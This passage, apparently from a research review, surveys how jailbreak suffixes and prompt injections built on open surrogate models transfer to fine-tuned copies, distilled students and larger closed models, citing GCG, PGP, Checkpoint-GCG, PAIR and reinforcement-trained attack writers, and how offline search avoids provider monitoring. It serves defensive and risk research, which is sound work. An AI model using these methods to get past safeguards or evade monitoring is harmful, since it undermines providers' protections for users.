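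The researchers could then restore the part of the target's refusal signal that a transferred suffix had removed, without changing the target's other activations. If the target refused again, the suffix must have worked by suppressing refusal; otherwise, it must have worked in some other way. Only the developer could run this experiment on a closed model, because nobody else can read or change its activations.

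## Shared base models, distillation and training data

An attack that exploits a quirk of its surrogate can also work on a second model that shares the quirk. Many models start from the same weights, because companies often build products by fine-tuning a released model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Models can also share quirks because one was trained on the other's answers, which is called distillation, or because both were trained on the same text. Shared weights have the clearest effect on transfer.

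### From a released model to its fine-tuned copies

Tan and colleagues studied an attacker who can download a released model and knows that a company has fine-tuned it, but cannot query the company's version. To stand in for such private models, they fine-tuned each of eight released chat models on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics, with a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Seven of the chat models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and one had 13 billion. Like the original models, the fine-tuned versions still refused almost all plain harmful requests.

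GCG suffixes built on a copy's parent consistently transferred better than suffixes built on unrelated models. On average, they worked on both the parent and its copies 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the parent. GCG run directly on the copies succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. An attacker with access only to the parent therefore succeeded between a third and slightly more than half as often as one with access to the copy.

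Another comparison shows that transfer depends heavily on the exact weights. Suffixes optimised jointly on Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B had a transfer rate of 40.2% on copies of Llama 2-7B but only 0.6% on copies of Llama 2-13B, which is in the same family but has different weights. Direct attacks also succeeded less often on the 13B copies (29.6% against 47.4%), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in transfer.

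Tan and colleagues next tested whether a parent's activations could be used to predict which attacks would survive fine-tuning. They ran GCG attacks on the parent, recorded its activations at every layer, and labelled each attack by whether it worked on both the parent and a particular fine-tuned copy. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that separate two groups of activations with a flat boundary) on the labels from four copies and tested them on the fifth. For Llama 2-7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards, even when the fifth copy was the only one trained on mathematics.

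Their explanation is that light fine-tuning preserves the parts of the representation that matter for safety, so an attack that evades them in the parent also evades them in the copy. However, the labels somewhat inflate the probes' scores. Attacks that failed on the parent are labelled as not transferring, so a probe can score well partly by recognising attacks that never worked.

The researchers also built an attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), that uses such probes to steer the search towards text likely to keep working after fine-tuning. Its average transfer rate was 63% to 89%, and for all eight parents it beat GCG run directly on the copies. Replacing GCG's gradient search with an evolutionary one produced the smaller part of the gain. On the copies of Llama 2-7B, ordinary GCG suffixes from the parent averaged 24%, PGP with a gradient search 57%, and PGP with the evolutionary search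 70%. Further training on human preferences lowered PGP's rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

PGP often worked more than 60% of the time even on copies of a different parent, though a matching parent usually gave better results, so shared weights help this attack but are not essential. PGP may transfer between families more easily than GCG because its search can start from handwritten jailbreak phrases, and a filter that blocks unnatural text did not stop it. It shares both traits with the readable attacks that have transferred between families in other experiments.

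### Rearranging the weights before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues' defence, PGP-Guard, makes the inherited weights less useful to an attacker. Before fine-tuning the model as usual, the company secretly shuffles the order of the hidden units in parts of the network. It also multiplies some of the numbers used in attention by random factors and divides others by the same factors, so the changes cancel out. Neither step changes the model's output for any input.

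This defence reduced PGP's transfer rate on copies of four parents from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. None of the six existing defences in the same test brought the rate below 47% for any parent. Attackers could guess the rearrangement and fine-tune their own surrogate to match, but the best of ten random guesses raised the rate only to about 30% on average, and each guess took about 12 GPU-hours.

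Why the defence works is unclear. The attack is text, and two models that compute the same function must respond to it identically, as in the proof by Gupta and colleagues. Rearranging the weights therefore gives no protection until fine-tuning begins, so the benefit must come from the rearranged model learning differently. The scaling could cause this, because it changes how strongly each training step affects each weight, but shuffling alone should not, because standard training adjusts a hidden unit the same way in any position. If scaling is the reason, the defence may work by moving the copy further from its parent than ordinary fine-tuning would, rather than by hiding anything.

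### A defended Llama and its relatives

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested transfer between closely related but not identical models. They targeted models that developers had fine-tuned to ignore instructions planted in the data the models read. Standard GCG rarely breaks the strongest of these defences, so they used Checkpoint-GCG. It first attacks an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through the defensive training while it is still vulnerable. It then uses the resulting suffix to start the attack on the next checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. The method needs these checkpoints, which outsiders seldom have for a company's model but do have for a surrogate they train themselves.

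Yang and colleagues optimised one suffix on ten prompts, using Llama-3-8B with a defence called SecAlign as the surrogate. The suffix made the surrogate obey a planted instruction to print a fixed word in 75.3% of held-out prompts. They then tried the same suffix on Meta-SecAlign-8B, Meta's version of Llama-3.1-8B with a later version of the defence. It worked on 63.9% of 198 prompts, about 85% of its success rate on the surrogate. Standard GCG suffixes scored 0% on both models, so there was no working attack to transfer.

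Suffixes built on defended versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2-1.5B had a transfer rate of 0%. Those surrogates used the same SecAlign defence as the Llama surrogate, so a shared defence was not enough for transfer. This supports the family view better than the failure of Qwen injections on GPT-5 does, because this target was clearly vulnerable to suffixes from a related model. However, the result does not isolate the effect of shared weights, because Yang and colleagues treat Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 as different base models, and the Llama surrogate shared both a family and a related defence with the target. The attack also only had to make the target print a word, which is easier than causing a harmful action.

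### Measuring how alike two models are

Related models might share vulnerabilities because they represent inputs in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue that such similarity also explains transfer between unrelated models. Their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, is the latest version of the study that measured transfer by AUROC.

Their similarity measure compares which prompts each model places close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations were nearest, and drew a link to each. The similarity of two models is then

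links that both models have / links that at least one of them has.

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for a typical prompt, they have 150 distinct neighbours in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. If the neighbours were random, the models would share about one of the 100 and score about 0.005.

Angell and colleagues studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on every model. They then compared similarity with transfer for 380 pairs of models. This total counts each pair twice, once in each order, but the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer, so there are only 190 distinct data points.

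No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. He added that models in the same family may be similar because they share training data or because developers distilled one from another. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that result is based on only six models, or 15 pairs. Three of the six were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so family resemblance could explain much of the trend.

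A listener at the talk raised a stronger objection. A model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet it would refuse harmful requests only after the training. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is more convincing. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the example still shows that similarity on harmless prompts is not enough to determine whether a particular attack will transfer.

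### Making a surrogate more like its target

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues increased it by distillation. They trained one model, the student, to imitate the answers of a teacher from another family, then used the student as a surrogate for the teacher. There were three pairs:

- Llama 3.1-8B taught Qwen2.5-7B.
- Qwen2.5-7B taught Llama 3.2-3B.
- Gemma 2-27B taught Qwen2.5-14B.

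The researchers trained each student once on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of such requests to the training data. They never sent the teacher a harmful request during training, which a cautious attacker would also avoid with a commercial model.

Similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training, and similarity levelled off well before the students had seen all the answers.

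Transfer also rose after distillation. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student had higher average success on the teacher than before. New GCG suffixes optimised on the distilled students also transferred better than those optimised on the original students. These results, from models of different families that shared no starting weights, support the old suspicion that training on ChatGPT's answers made Vicuna a good surrogate for GPT-3.5.

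Greater similarity between the models may not fully explain why distillation increased transfer. The researchers measured transfer on jailbreaks that passed a strength threshold on the student, and the student changed during training. If the added refusals made it harder to break, only the stronger jailbreaks would still have passed, and those would probably work better on any target, as the robustness view predicts. A useful control would be to train the same student on a third model's answers, with the same refusals mixed in, and test its attacks on the original teacher. If transfer rose just as much, imitation of that particular teacher would not be the cause.

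Distilling one model into another from the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, hardly changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has limited capacity to imitate the larger one, and that developers have often already trained both on the same data or distilled one from the other. If so, distillation would help an attacker little when a model from the target's family is available, and more when the only surrogates come from other developers.

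### Similar neighbours in different coordinates

Gupta and colleagues found that independently trained models encode the same text in almost unrelated directions. This can still be consistent with attacks transferring through shared representations, because the neighbour measure does not depend on direction. Suppose one model represents three prompts as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (9, 0), and another represents them as (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 9). The first two prompts are close together and the third is far away in both models, so each prompt has the same neighbours in both, even though the two models' vectors for it are at right angles, with a cosine of zero.

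Two models can therefore group inputs in the same way but represent them with different coordinates. An attack copied from one model's internal representations to the other's then fails, but an attack made in text can still transfer. If a role-play story causes one model to represent a harmful request much like harmless fiction, it may do the same in another model that groups texts similarly.

This makes the two findings compatible, but it does not show that every text attack works through shared grouping. In *AnchorRep*, greater similarity did not help GCG suffixes transfer between model families, though that study measured similarity differently. Angell and colleagues tested 33 strategies, most of which were not optimised suffixes, and report that attacks built around a persona transferred far more often than those that hid the request in a cipher. They suggest that attacks in ordinary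 language exploit what models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models, though some targets may have failed to decode the cipher.

### When harmless data carries a trait

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that are not visible in the teacher's answers. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning as the transfer of undesirable characteristics through distillation meant to teach only harmless behaviour. In the best-known demonstration, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

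A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and student begin with the same weights, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own change, take the product of the two directions:

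Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves partly in the same direction. This is true even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If the two models began with different weights, Δ has no particular meaning for the student, and the argument fails.

Angell and colleagues' distillation must have worked differently, because their teachers and students came from different families. Their students trained on real answers to ordinary instructions, and could learn from the content which requests call for similar treatment. A hidden trait might pass between two fine-tuned copies of one Llama model, but an attacker who improves a surrogate by distilling a closed model into an unrelated open one has to rely on the content of the closed model's answers. Konig and colleagues tested how well hidden traits transfer.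 They altered the behaviour of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B teachers by shifting their activations to varying degrees, then trained students on harmless data alone to measure how much of the altered behaviour they picked up.

The effect of shared training text is harder to isolate when neither model starts from the other's weights or learns from its answers. Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers showed that attacks can transfer between models that share data and a design but not weights. Language models from one family usually share text, architecture and training methods, and sometimes weights, so comparing families cannot separate these influences. A direct test would be to train several language models from different random starts, some on the same text and some on different text of similar quality, and compare how well attacks transfer within and between the two groups.

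### Unauthorised copies of closed models

Closed models may have student models that their developers never approved. The 2026 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes "adversarial distillation" as a growing concern. This usually means covertly collecting a closed model's outputs, often in violation of its terms of use, and training another model on them. The main targets include the model's written reasoning, its mathematical and scientific skills, and its ability to write code and use software tools.

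The brief focuses on stolen capabilities and missing safeguards rather than attacks on the teacher. But if someone releases the weights of such a student, attackers could use it as a surrogate for the closed model it imitates. None of the experiments discussed here tested this with a suspected unauthorised copy. The closest evidence comes from Angell and colleagues' three teacher-student pairs, in which the teachers were open models and the researchers controlled all the training data.

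Unauthorised distillation is likely to involve enough data to raise similarity, because 52,000 answers were more than enough in Angell and colleagues' experiment. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a student may learn strong coding skills while learning little, if any, of its teacher's safety training. Angell and colleagues deliberately preserved their students' refusals, but a student without them could be too easy to break to be a good surrogate, as Qwen3-4B may have been for GPT-5.

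Testing whether a model was distilled from a particular closed model would require a comparison model of similar size and robustness that had not learned from the same teacher. Researchers could build attacks on both models and try them on the alleged teacher and on another closed model. If the suspected copy's attacks transferred better only to the alleged teacher, that would point to distillation, whereas better transfer to both targets would suggest that the copy was a better surrogate in general. A suitable comparison model is hard to find because developers seldom disclose all their training data and an open model may have learned from several closed ones.

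Attackers could distil their own surrogate from a target model's answers to harmless questions, much as Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on a digit classifier's labels in 2016. Harmless questions are less likely to get an account banned than repeated jailbreak attempts, and Angell gives the risk of a ban as one reason to develop attacks on an open model first.

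## Whether a larger size gap weakens transfer

A surrogate that an attacker distils or downloads is usually many times smaller than a closed target. If its attacks fail on the target, the size gap could explain the failure, but the larger model has often had different safety training too, and it always comes from a different training run.

Size can also matter without the gap mattering. Large models may resist every attack better, and small surrogates may produce better or worse attacks whatever the target. Let s and t be the logarithms of the surrogate's and the target's size. A simple model of how the transfer rate depends on size is

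A·s + B·t + C·|t − s|,

where A is the effect of the surrogate's size, B the effect of the target's size and C the effect of the gap. Most experiments use one small surrogate and several larger targets. Then s never changes and |t − s| is just t − s, so the results reveal only the sum B + C. Finding C takes attacks that travel in both directions, or pairs of separately trained models of the same size for comparison.

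### A cheap search with a low ceiling

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute used by attacks in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. They ran GCG for up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests. They first attacked several models directly, then replayed suffixes from Qwen2.5-0.5B on Qwen3-8B.

| Model attacked | TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Success within ten steps | Successes per 1,000 TFLOPs |
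|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 81% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 73% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached | 36% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, suffixes from Qwen2.5-0.5B | never reached | 15% | 4.9 |

The compute needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, mostly because the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute. The search needed only about a third more steps.

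The transferred suffixes took little computing, but their success rate on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few steps and then levelled off at 15%, however much more computing was allowed. The last column seems to be the final success rate divided by the computing used. (This reading is based on the figures, because the formula in the paper would give an average success rate instead.) If so, the transferred attack used about 30 TFLOPs per request, compared with about 560 for the direct attack on Qwen2.5-7B. For the same computing, an attacker who only needs some of many requests to succeed would get nearly four times as many successes from the transferred attack. But an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request has a 15% chance, and running the search for longer doesn't improve it.

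The comparison uses different targets because Ehghaghi and colleagues never attacked Qwen3-8B directly. The closest model they did attack, Qwen3-4B, was much harder to break than Qwen2.5-7B. On a second set of 100 requests, the advantage was smaller. Transfer succeeded 6% of the time, or 1.8 successes per 1,000 TFLOPs, compared with 1.1 for the direct attack on Qwen2.5-7B. The totals also appear to leave out the judge, since running it once would take about 30 TFLOPs by the paper's formula. An attacker who needs a judge would therefore save less compute.

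There is also some doubt about which surrogate Ehghaghi and colleagues used. Their methods section names Tulu3-8B-DPO, a version of Llama 3.1, but their results, tables and figures name Qwen2.5-0.5B. If they used Tulu, the surrogate and target would be the same size and the experiment would not test a size gap. The compute figures fit the smaller model. A single GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 200 TFLOPs, so a 15% success rate could not have yielded 4.9 successes per 1,000 TFLOPs.

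Even so, the low ceiling is weak evidence that a size gap hurts transfer. Each step on the small model takes about 13 TFLOPs, so 30 TFLOPs covers only two or three steps. The search presumably stopped as soon as the suffix worked on the surrogate. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps on several surrogates at once. The 0.5-billion-parameter model may have been a poor surrogate because it broke so quickly, and a larger model that broke as easily might have done no better. Replaying suffixes from Qwen2.5-7B on Qwen3-8B would have tested this.

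The direct attacks show that training can greatly change how vulnerable a model is, even when its size stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, saved after successive stages of training. GCG succeeded on every request against the base model, 31% after training on example answers, 52% after preference optimisation and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra safety training raised GCG's success on Qwen3-4B from 36% to 67%, perhaps because that training used attacks in ordinary language.

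The effect of model size also depends on the kind of attack. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, GCG's success rate fell by 26 percentage points, while that of ready-made jailbreak templates fell only from 99% to 94%. A large target therefore offers some protection against a short gradient search, but very little against a template that takes almost no effort to try.

### A new size is also a new training run

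Models of different sizes in the same family are usually trained separately from scratch, and that alone changes which attacks work. Chang and colleagues measured this effect by keeping size, data and safety training fixed and repeating only the pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 datasets.

The corrected correlation between two models' weaknesses was 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run. It fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Chang and colleagues found a similar drop in correlation at 150 and 300 million parameters.

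Some of the loss from a small Qwen model to a large one would therefore occur between two Qwen models of equal size. For readable attacks, that part may be small. The prompts that most often broke one model succeeded only 7% less often on a model from another training run. Chang and colleagues used public jailbreaks that were not optimised on either model. A GCG suffix is fitted to one model's gradients, so its success rate would probably fall more.

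Attacks can also transfer from large models to small ones. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built jailbreaks on three models, including Llama 3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, and tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer varied with the pair of models and the attack method, but the small models most susceptible to it included the two smallest, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. Llama 3-70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as either.

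That result is weaker evidence against an effect of the size gap than it looks, because OPT-125M was never trained to refuse, so an attack had little to overcome. Its replies can also count as unsafe without being useful. In the paper's example of a successful transfer, the request is about automating hate speech, and OPT-125M rambles about a bot that might try to kill the speaker.

Smaller targets can be harder to attack than larger ones. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks built on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 37.9% of the time on Qwen3.5-0.8B, while Qwen3.5-9B was among the most susceptible targets. A size-gap effect could explain this, since the 9-billion-parameter model is closer in size to the surrogate, but so could a very small model's difficulty in following a complicated prompt. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest attack success rates, but their safeguards may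 explain that.

### Small surrogates in image classification

Researchers have tested size more directly on image classifiers, because training many versions of them takes relatively little compute. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks of different depths on handwritten digits, with 500 units per hidden layer, and attacked each network with adversarial images built using the others. The table gives the percentage of these images that each target misclassified.

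| Hidden layers in the surrogate | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

This experiment can separate the effects because it includes attacks in both directions. Attacks from deeper surrogates transferred much less well (down the columns). The target's depth made little difference (along the rows), and the most distant target was never the hardest to attack. The widest gap, between no hidden layers and eight, produced both the highest rate in the table and one of the lowest, depending on which network was the surrogate. In the simple model, A is clearly negative, while B and C are close to zero.

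Smaller surrogates also usually worked better in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Multi-step attacks built on ResNet-18 fooled two VGG networks and the smaller of two DenseNets more often than attacks built on the much deeper ResNet-101, but the ResNet-101 attacks did better on the larger DenseNet (43.2% against 35.8%). Likewise, the smaller DenseNet was the better surrogate for three of four targets, all except the large ResNet-101. Both exceptions are consistent with a larger size gap weakening transfer, but they disappeared when the researchers used a single-step attack.

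Later studies show a less consistent effect of surrogate size. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also found ResNet-18 to be the best surrogate of those it tested, but attributes this to a loss that curves less around each image. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' explanation, in which size affects transfer only through the smoothness of the loss. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested commercial image services, reports that adding layers and parameters to the surrogate did not consistently help or hurt transfer.

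Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer across the size gap that attackers usually face. They built attacks on four small classifiers with 3.5 to 8.1 million parameters and tried them on eight others, most of them far larger. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of every network. The table shows the average percentage of 2,000 images that the targets still labelled correctly, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

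| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Attacks from ordinary surrogates | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target, and much better against targets with the same training. Awad and colleagues suggest that this training makes networks rely more on visible features, such as an animal's head and legs, and less on fine texture. An attack that disrupts these visible features works widely because many networks use them. They warn that if many developers adopt the defence, attackers will have more good surrogates.

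Two details of the design make the result less alarming. Awad and colleagues trained the networks to resist changes of up to 2 on a scale of 255, but the attacks changed pixels by up to 16. Direct attacks with changes of 5 left most of the defended networks with an accuracy of about 10%, so these networks had little protection against changes of 16. Training against such small changes may also have made the networks unusually good surrogates. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) examines the finding that adversarial training against very small changes produces better surrogates than ordinary training. It describes a trade-off in which this training makes the loss smoother but also changes how well the surrogate's gradients match the target's.

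Making a surrogate more robust does not seem to improve transfer indefinitely. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers by robustness, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the result suggests that going from no adversarial training to some affects transfer more than adding further robustness.

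Awad and colleagues also set out to study the effect of size, but they had no large surrogates, so their results can't separate the effect of the target's size from that of the gap. Their full results do show a strong combined effect among ordinary networks. On average across the four ordinary surrogates, MobileNetV3-Large (5.5 million parameters) labelled 18% of the attack images correctly, ResNet-152 (60 million) labelled 24%, and EfficientNetV2-L (119 million) labelled 52%. The larger networks also tended to be more accurate without an attack, but by a much smaller margin.

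Among adversarially trained networks, the effect of target size nearly disappeared. When both surrogate and target had this training, MobileNetV3-Large labelled 9% of the images correctly and EfficientNetV2-L 14%. The 22-fold difference in target size corresponded to an accuracy gap of about 34 percentage points with ordinary training and 5 with adversarial training. Architecture also mattered. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, was the best of the ordinarily trained surrogates against ViT-Base, which has the same design and 15 times as many parameters, though it was the worst or nearly the worst against most other targets.

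### A weaker model writing the attacks

In PAIR and TAP, one language model writes attacks and tries them directly on another. The attacker model is not a surrogate, so the two models need not share a weakness, and the size gap between them means something different from the gap between a surrogate and its target.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that the models would not refuse to write attacks. They ran four attack methods against 29 targets, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

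They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The median of the fitted curves, leaving out four early Llama models that fitted badly, is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 50% on the test and the target 73%, the gap is about −1 and the predicted rate falls to 7%. If the scores are reversed, the predicted rate rises to 72%. No pair with a gap below −3.5 had a success rate above 20%.

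However, a larger model is not always more capable. Llama 2-70B scored 32% on the test after fine-tuning, while the newer Qwen2.5-3B scored 37% with about a twentieth as many parameters, so an old large model can be a weaker attacker than a recent small one. Attackers' success also correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics, which Panfilov and colleagues tentatively link to skill at persuasion.

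The fitted relation is also better evidence about the effect of attacker capability than about the effect of the gap. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each target, and for a single target the gap changes only when the attacker does. The slope therefore shows that more capable models write better attacks. If only the gap mattered, different targets would have the same curve. The curve from the Qwen2.5 models did predict success on closed reasoning models well, but success on Llama 3 models was lower at the same gap, and Llama 2 and Llama 3-8B resisted even far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to those models' safety training.

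Results across a size gap can differ greatly depending on whether the smaller model is the attacker or the model the attack was developed against. As an attacker, Qwen3-8B broke gpt-oss-120B on most requests, but conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed against Qwen3-8B almost never worked on the larger model.

### The comparison still missing

No experiment on language models has isolated the effect of the size gap, but indirect evidence suggests that it is small. Hofer and colleagues' single-task injections lost most of their effectiveness between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B but almost none between the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models. If a larger gap steadily weakened transfer, their effectiveness would have kept falling. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, the suffixes that transferred better went from a 1-billion-parameter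 Llama to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen with less safety training. Absolute size may still matter, since Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted transfer better when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

Size therefore probably explains only a small part of the decline in transfer from small open models to large closed ones, and less than safety training or a change of family. The main evidence against this is that resistance rose steadily with size among Awad and colleagues' ordinary classifiers, which may be due to the targets' size alone.

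A proper test would train one family of language models at several sizes, with several pretraining runs at each size and the same data and safety training for all. Researchers would optimise attacks on each model until all the attacks worked equally well on their own surrogates, so that no search ended early on an easy one, and then try each attack on every other model. Testing transfer between models of equal size from different runs would show how much is lost without a size gap. Attacking each target directly would show how much of the remaining loss is due to the target's general resistance to attack. Repeating the test with a second kind of safety training, and with both suffixes and readable attacks, would show whether the effect of size depends on the training or the type of attack. In image classifiers, it depended on the training.

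A partial test is already possible because Chang and colleagues have published their models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, along with a record of which prompts broke each one. Researchers could compare the correlation between sizes with the correlation between runs of the same size, although results from a sevenfold gap between very small models may not apply to larger ones. Extending the test to larger models would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

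## What open weights give an attacker of closed frontier models

An attacker can already query a closed model, so a successful transfer does not by itself show that open weights made the attacker more dangerous. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant measure is marginal risk, which is how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already allow.

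To estimate the risk that open models add, an analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, asks whether new defences could remove it, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons. They found this analysis incomplete in six, and none of the seven concerned attacks on other models.

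For transfer, the comparison is between two attackers with the same money and the same number of queries, only one of whom has open weights. For a single target, a simple version is

marginal risk = P(success with open weights) − P(success without them).

When Hofer and colleagues searched for injections by querying GPT-5 directly, about 4.5% of attempts succeeded. Injections optimised on small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. Even if the two methods never succeeded on the same cases, using both would raise the attacker's success rate to 5.5% at most. The benefit of open models is harder to estimate for attacks in ordinary language. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues got 70% of their conversations from gpt-oss-120B to work on GPT-5, but they did not run a direct search of equal size on GPT-5 for comparison.

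Releasing another small open-weight model adds almost nothing for attackers, because they can already download many similar ones. Taking away all open-weight models, however, might change a great deal.

### Direct search and offline search

An attacker has four broad options, which differ in cost and in what the closed model's provider can notice.

| Route | Main cost | What the target's provider can see beforehand |
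|---|---|---|
| Search by querying the target | Queries, and a model to write the attempts | Every attempt |
| Optimise offline on a surrogate | Processor time | Nothing |
| Train an open model to write attacks | A training run, with queries to the models it trains against | The training queries, if the target is one of those models |
| Misuse an open model instead | Hardware to run it, and perhaps some fine-tuning | Nothing |

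Searching for an attack by querying the closed model directly is conspicuous, and a provider that looks for such query patterns can close the attacker's account. Hofer and colleagues' settings for TAP allowed roughly 100 candidate injections for one task. Their universal search tried each candidate on 18 tasks, which could take well over a thousand queries.

Open weights can also help an attacker because closed models sometimes refuse to write attacks. When GPT-5-mini was the attacker model, about 47% of searches ended with an empty text or a refusal, and rewording its instructions only halved that share. Some of its injections contained a warning to the target that they were malicious. Fine-tuning an open attacker model, as Panfilov and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

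Offline search on a surrogate is private unless the attacker runs the surrogate through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that host open models know which models their customers run and could cooperate with developers on monitoring.

A low transfer rate removes much of this advantage. If finished attacks work 1% of the time, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average to get one success, about as many queries as a direct search makes for one task. The attacker keeps more of the advantage with prompt injection, because failed injections appear in the victims' accounts rather than the attacker's.

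*Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that attackers in realistic conditions have to work offline, because they cannot see whether the victim's agent still finished the user's task. Its surrogate was GPT-5-nano, a cheap closed model, so attackers don't always need open weights to work on a surrogate, although OpenAI could have watched the queries.

Success rates for offline search range widely. Attacks that *JailBound* built on Qwen2.5-14B worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, far more often than Hofer and colleagues' injections worked on any Claude or GPT model. For products with filters around the model, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports 33% success on its own test system for attacks built without access to the target pipeline. The same approach reached 71% when the researchers could query the target, but it took 507 hours of processor time instead of 15.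 The 33% is somewhat inflated because, to save time, the researchers picked the best attacks by trying them on the target's individual filters.

### Training an open model to write attacks

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to write injections by rewarding it each time one of its texts makes a target obey. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained an open Qwen3 model with four billion parameters this way. When the model was trained directly against recent OpenAI models, every attempt failed, so it had no successes to learn from. Training it in stages against progressively tougher models worked.

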